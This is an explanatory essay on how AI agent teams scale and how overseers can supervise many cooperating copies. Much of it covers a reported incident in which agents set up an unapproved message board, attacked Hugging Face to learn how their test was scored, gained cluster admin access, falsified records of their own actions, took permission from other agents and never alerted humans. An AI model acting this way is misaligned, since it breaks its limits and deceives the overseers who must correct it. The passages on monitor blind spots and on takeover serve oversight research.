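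Training agents to work together could raise λ, as Understanding AI predicts. The benefit would grow with team size. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 would make a team of four 1.3 times as fast as before, and a team of 10,000 more than six times as fast. An experiment with four agents, such as Jha and colleagues' training runs, could therefore show a much smaller benefit from teamwork training than a company running thousands of agents would get.

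### Whether more agents solve harder problems

λ describes how soon a team reaches a given result. Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, asks instead how much extra agents help with harder problems. He grants that they often save time, but argues that they add much less to what he calls intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems that fewer agents can't.

Naam compares several ways in which output might depend on the number of agents. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling it takes 4 times as many agents with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many with 0.2, and 1,024 times as many with 0.1. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, such as five points on a test. Under sub-logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic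 growth, though he would like more data.

Ord's estimate and Naam's can both be right. Suppose an agent's score rises by five points whenever it works ten times as long. If λ = 0.5, 100 agents work ten times as fast as one, so they score five points more in the same time. With 10,000 agents, the gain is ten points. The team's speed grows as a power of the number of agents, but its score grows only with the logarithm of that number. A single agent could match the score of the 10,000 by working 100 times as long, much as the smaller Opus 5.5 teams caught up with the larger one.

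Test scores may also make extra agents look less useful than they are. The best single Opus 5 agent scored about 90.5% on BrowseComp, so a team could gain at most about 9.5 points, and some of the remaining questions may be nearly impossible to answer. When scores level off near the top of a test, we can't infer from them how much the same agents would add on a problem nobody has solved.

Naam's argument is weakest where a team succeeds at something a single agent fails at even with extra time. Park and colleagues found one such case in the game LP85, where a single agent barely advanced even with five times the usual number of actions. The team had only five agents, so the result shows that a few cooperating agents can add ability, but not whether a thousand more would add any further.

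### AI research by many copies

The number of useful copies matters most for forecasts of AI research. If AI systems can improve their own software, they could run more copies on the same chips, and those copies could improve the software faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly accelerating progress.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research organisation Forethought have modelled this loop. Naam points out that in their illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to λ = 1. Davidson and Eth also assume that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Alan Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect in a 2026 paper, in which doubling "effective research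 labor" makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, for a given level of software.

A simplified example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. The table shows how long the later doublings take if the first takes 12 months.

| Effect of twice as many copies on research speed | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
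|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times, as in Chan and colleagues' model | 12 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 times, as in Davidson and Eth's (λ = 1) | 12 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.62 times (λ = 0.7) | 12 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 1.41 times (λ = 0.5) | 12 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Progress accelerates in the first three rows and slows down in the last. The dividing line in this example is λ = 0.58, which is inside the range Ord estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the copies would add a fixed amount to the speed while the work kept multiplying, so progress would eventually slow down. The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, and the example ignores that better software also makes each copy more capable.

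Naam thinks the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, and tentatively estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong. He also expects self-improvement to need new concepts. Many agents can search through known options in parallel, but he sees less reason to think they can produce conceptual breakthroughs. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose by only about 60%. If tokens measured labour, this would imply an exponent of only about 0.1. But experiments also need chips, which extra agents don't supply, and counting experiments doesn't show whether the agents helped researchers choose better ones.

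Understanding AI replies that speed and ability are less distinct in AI research than in most work. A swarm that runs experiments on how to train models may help build a more intelligent model, even though the swarm itself doesn't become more intelligent. If 100 agents make a discovery only a year before ten would have, the company still gets a better model a year earlier, and copies of that model can do the next round of research. A smaller team can catch up on a fixed test if it gets more time, but when companies compete, the standard they have to meet keeps rising.

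AI research may also suit teams better than Ord's range suggests. In Park and colleagues' experiments, teams had the greatest advantage on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, and Understanding AI notes that much AI research fits this description. One agent can find a better training method, measure the improvement and share the method with the rest. This argument is more convincing for small changes that can be tested quickly than for ideas that only a large, expensive training run can confirm.

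The time that experiments take sets another limit. If a third of a research project's time is spent waiting for results that extra agents can't speed up, adding agents can make the whole project at most three times as fast. Brown doesn't expect AI research to become a hundred times faster any time soon, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold speed-up.

Measured effects are still smaller than that. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. It added that the model was far from being able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. These measures cover all uses of AI at the company, including single agents, so they don't isolate what swarms contribute.

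In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord also said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. An estimate of λ isn't enough to predict the outcome, which depends equally on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In the example above, λ = 0.5 would be enough for acceleration if each doubling took only 1.3 times as much work as the last, but λ = 0.7 would not be enough if each took 1.7 times as much.

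## Overseeing many copies that cooperate

Someone supervising a single chain has one text to check, while a team produces one for every copy, plus the messages between them. The messages help a supervisor because agents have to put into words what they want others to know, but there can be too many to read. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds each, reading them would take a person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

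A team's plan may also be spread across several texts. Suppose one agent lists a company's suppliers, a second collects the names of its accountants and a third drafts a polite request for payment. Each text looks harmless on its own, and only somebody who reads all three can recognise the attempted fraud.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and no approved way to contact the others. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face,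 which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

These agents formed teams without being told to. Some with identical tasks worked together, and others became coordinators. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that originated with it. The agents also introduced personal mailboxes, requests to hold off, and vetoes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

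The agents coordinated unevenly. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Other agents overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. Yet some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could benefit only the rest of the group.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Others refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Objections could stop a particular step. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

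No agent alerted a human. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Others treated the message board as the proper authority and reported problems there.

### A record too large to read

The transcripts contained the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, and many were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read one transcript of 3 million tokens. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits.

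Those copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR had trouble checking the work because both the analysis and the original messages were hard to understand. The board's first request for help was a short string of capitalised words and codes. Other agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Because copies share habits, they can understand notes that are obscure to a person.

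The record was also incomplete because some agents exchanged files through other services. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

Automatic monitoring can cover far more text than people can. OpenAI already had models that read other models' reasoning and raise alarms, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already improved this system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar case.

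Misconduct can be easier to detect when many agents take part. If a monitor has only a 1% chance of catching each of 700 misbehaving agents, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is over 99.9%. But copies tend to produce similar output, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all. More agents also mean more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand will raise about 50 false alarms for every 50,000.

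Staff also have to recognise what an alarm means. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### How errors and bad ideas spread

Copies tend to fail on the same problems, so they probably share blind spots when they check one another's work. A second copy is therefore a weaker check than a second person who thinks differently, and adding more copies doesn't remove those blind spots.

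METR describes what may have been such a blind spot. An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleadingly innocent description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised the case did not make the deception clear. A second copy suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an internal research model. METR found no specific evidence that the copies it used as analysts had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

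When agents share state, they can also all come to rely on one agent's mistake. The agents believed the scoring program would check how they had found their answers as well as whether the answers were right. OpenAI's version didn't check how the answers were found. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

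The false belief persisted after the agents that first held it were gone. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then organised hundreds of others around the imagined check.

Other mistaken beliefs didn't last. When an agent predicted the next wave of crashes among the virtual computers they were using, others rejected its theory soon after the prediction failed. Their belief about the scoring was harder to test because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. Sharing findings helped Park and colleagues' teams when a score could confirm the findings, but without such a test, sharing can spread errors just as efficiently.

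Running more copies also makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. If one copy in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board, 10,000 independent copies have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. That agent may be the only one to break the rules if the copies are isolated, but others may follow if they can find one another's messages. In July, one agent founded the main board and about 1,200 used it.

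This means that a low rate of misconduct gives only limited reassurance. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold in a version of the same test. If that lowered each agent's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 agents would still have that 63% chance of at least one attack. The same instructions and software might also make other agents less willing to join an attack, but a test of agents working separately can't establish that.

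### Trusting the wrong agent

Some agents accepted permission from other agents that had no right to give it. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its task didn't authorise it to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had been authorised.

It's unclear how common this was. METR had AI analysts label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

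| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents therefore expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and far fewer mentioned following an assignment. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. The counts also don't show how many agents would have refused without encouragement from others, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this kind of deference occurs.

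OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose because its models generalised from training in which they were supposed to work with other agents. Noam Brown similarly suspected that they had learned to cooperate with any agent they met. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also training the model to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. We therefore can't tell from this incident how much of the behaviour was due to team training and how much to persistence and the unsolved tasks.

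There is still a general reason to expect team training to encourage too much trust. Under a team reward, doing what a teammate asks will usually pay if every teammate in training has the same goal. Suppose following a legitimate request brings a benefit of b, following an illegitimate one does harm of h, and a share q of requests are illegitimate. Following every request pays on average only if

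q < b / (b + h)

If the harm from following an illegitimate request is 99 times as large as the benefit from following a legitimate one, following requests without checking them is worthwhile only when fewer than 1% are illegitimate. In training with only loyal teammates, no requests are illegitimate, so an agent that checks where its instructions come from gets no more reward than one that doesn't.

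The danger extends beyond copies of one model. Understanding AI asks whether agents trained to collaborate could be tricked by unfamiliar agents on the internet into working against their users, or could persuade one another to pursue goals no user wanted.

Teaching agents to distrust everyone would lose much of the benefit of teamwork. CooperBench suggests that too much distrust of unverified claims may be one reason why pairs of programming agents failed. A narrower approach is to teach agents to treat information and permission differently. An agent can test a teammate's code before using it, but testing the code can't show whether the teammate was entitled to authorise an attack. The signatures that agents introduced in July had the same limitation, because they linked a message to a sender without giving that sender any authority. In August, OpenAI was still building training environments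 to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Rehearsal for a takeover, or poor security

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the incident in three lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself. According to the summary that Christiano and Wiblin published with the lectures, the incident "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". It differed mainly in that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

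His argument starts from training that makes models pursue high scores. If a task is hard enough, gaining control of the scoring may be easier than solving it, and access to more computers helps with that. The agents' later actions fit this pattern, since by July 19 they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger thezvi, paraphrases another interview, in which Christiano warns that humanity might struggle to recover from a similar incident with a far more capable model. The blogger agrees but suspects that many people don't believe this.

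Sceptics see no need to attribute aims to the agents. Breakthrough Journal, whose writers say they have no special expertise in AI, argues that the agents repeated tactics that training had rewarded. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames neglect of basic engineering practice. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent helps the company avoid responsibility.

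These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because a tactic learned in training can do harm whether or not anything like a wish lies behind it, and better security would help in either case. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a middle position. It calls the incident primarily a security failure that known methods would have prevented, but argues that controlling more capable agents will require new research. It also considers the agents still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

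The readings differ more in what they predict. If the agents were only exploiting a faulty test, repairing the tests and securing the computers should remove most of the danger. If they have a broader tendency to gather access and recruit one another, the behaviour could return on any sufficiently hard task. The 66 agents interested in shared infrastructure or login details offer some support for the second reading, although such access was also useful for cheating on the test.

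The evidence about concealment supports a more limited interpretation. METR found that agents often planned to deceive the scoring program and automatic security checks, but they reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.
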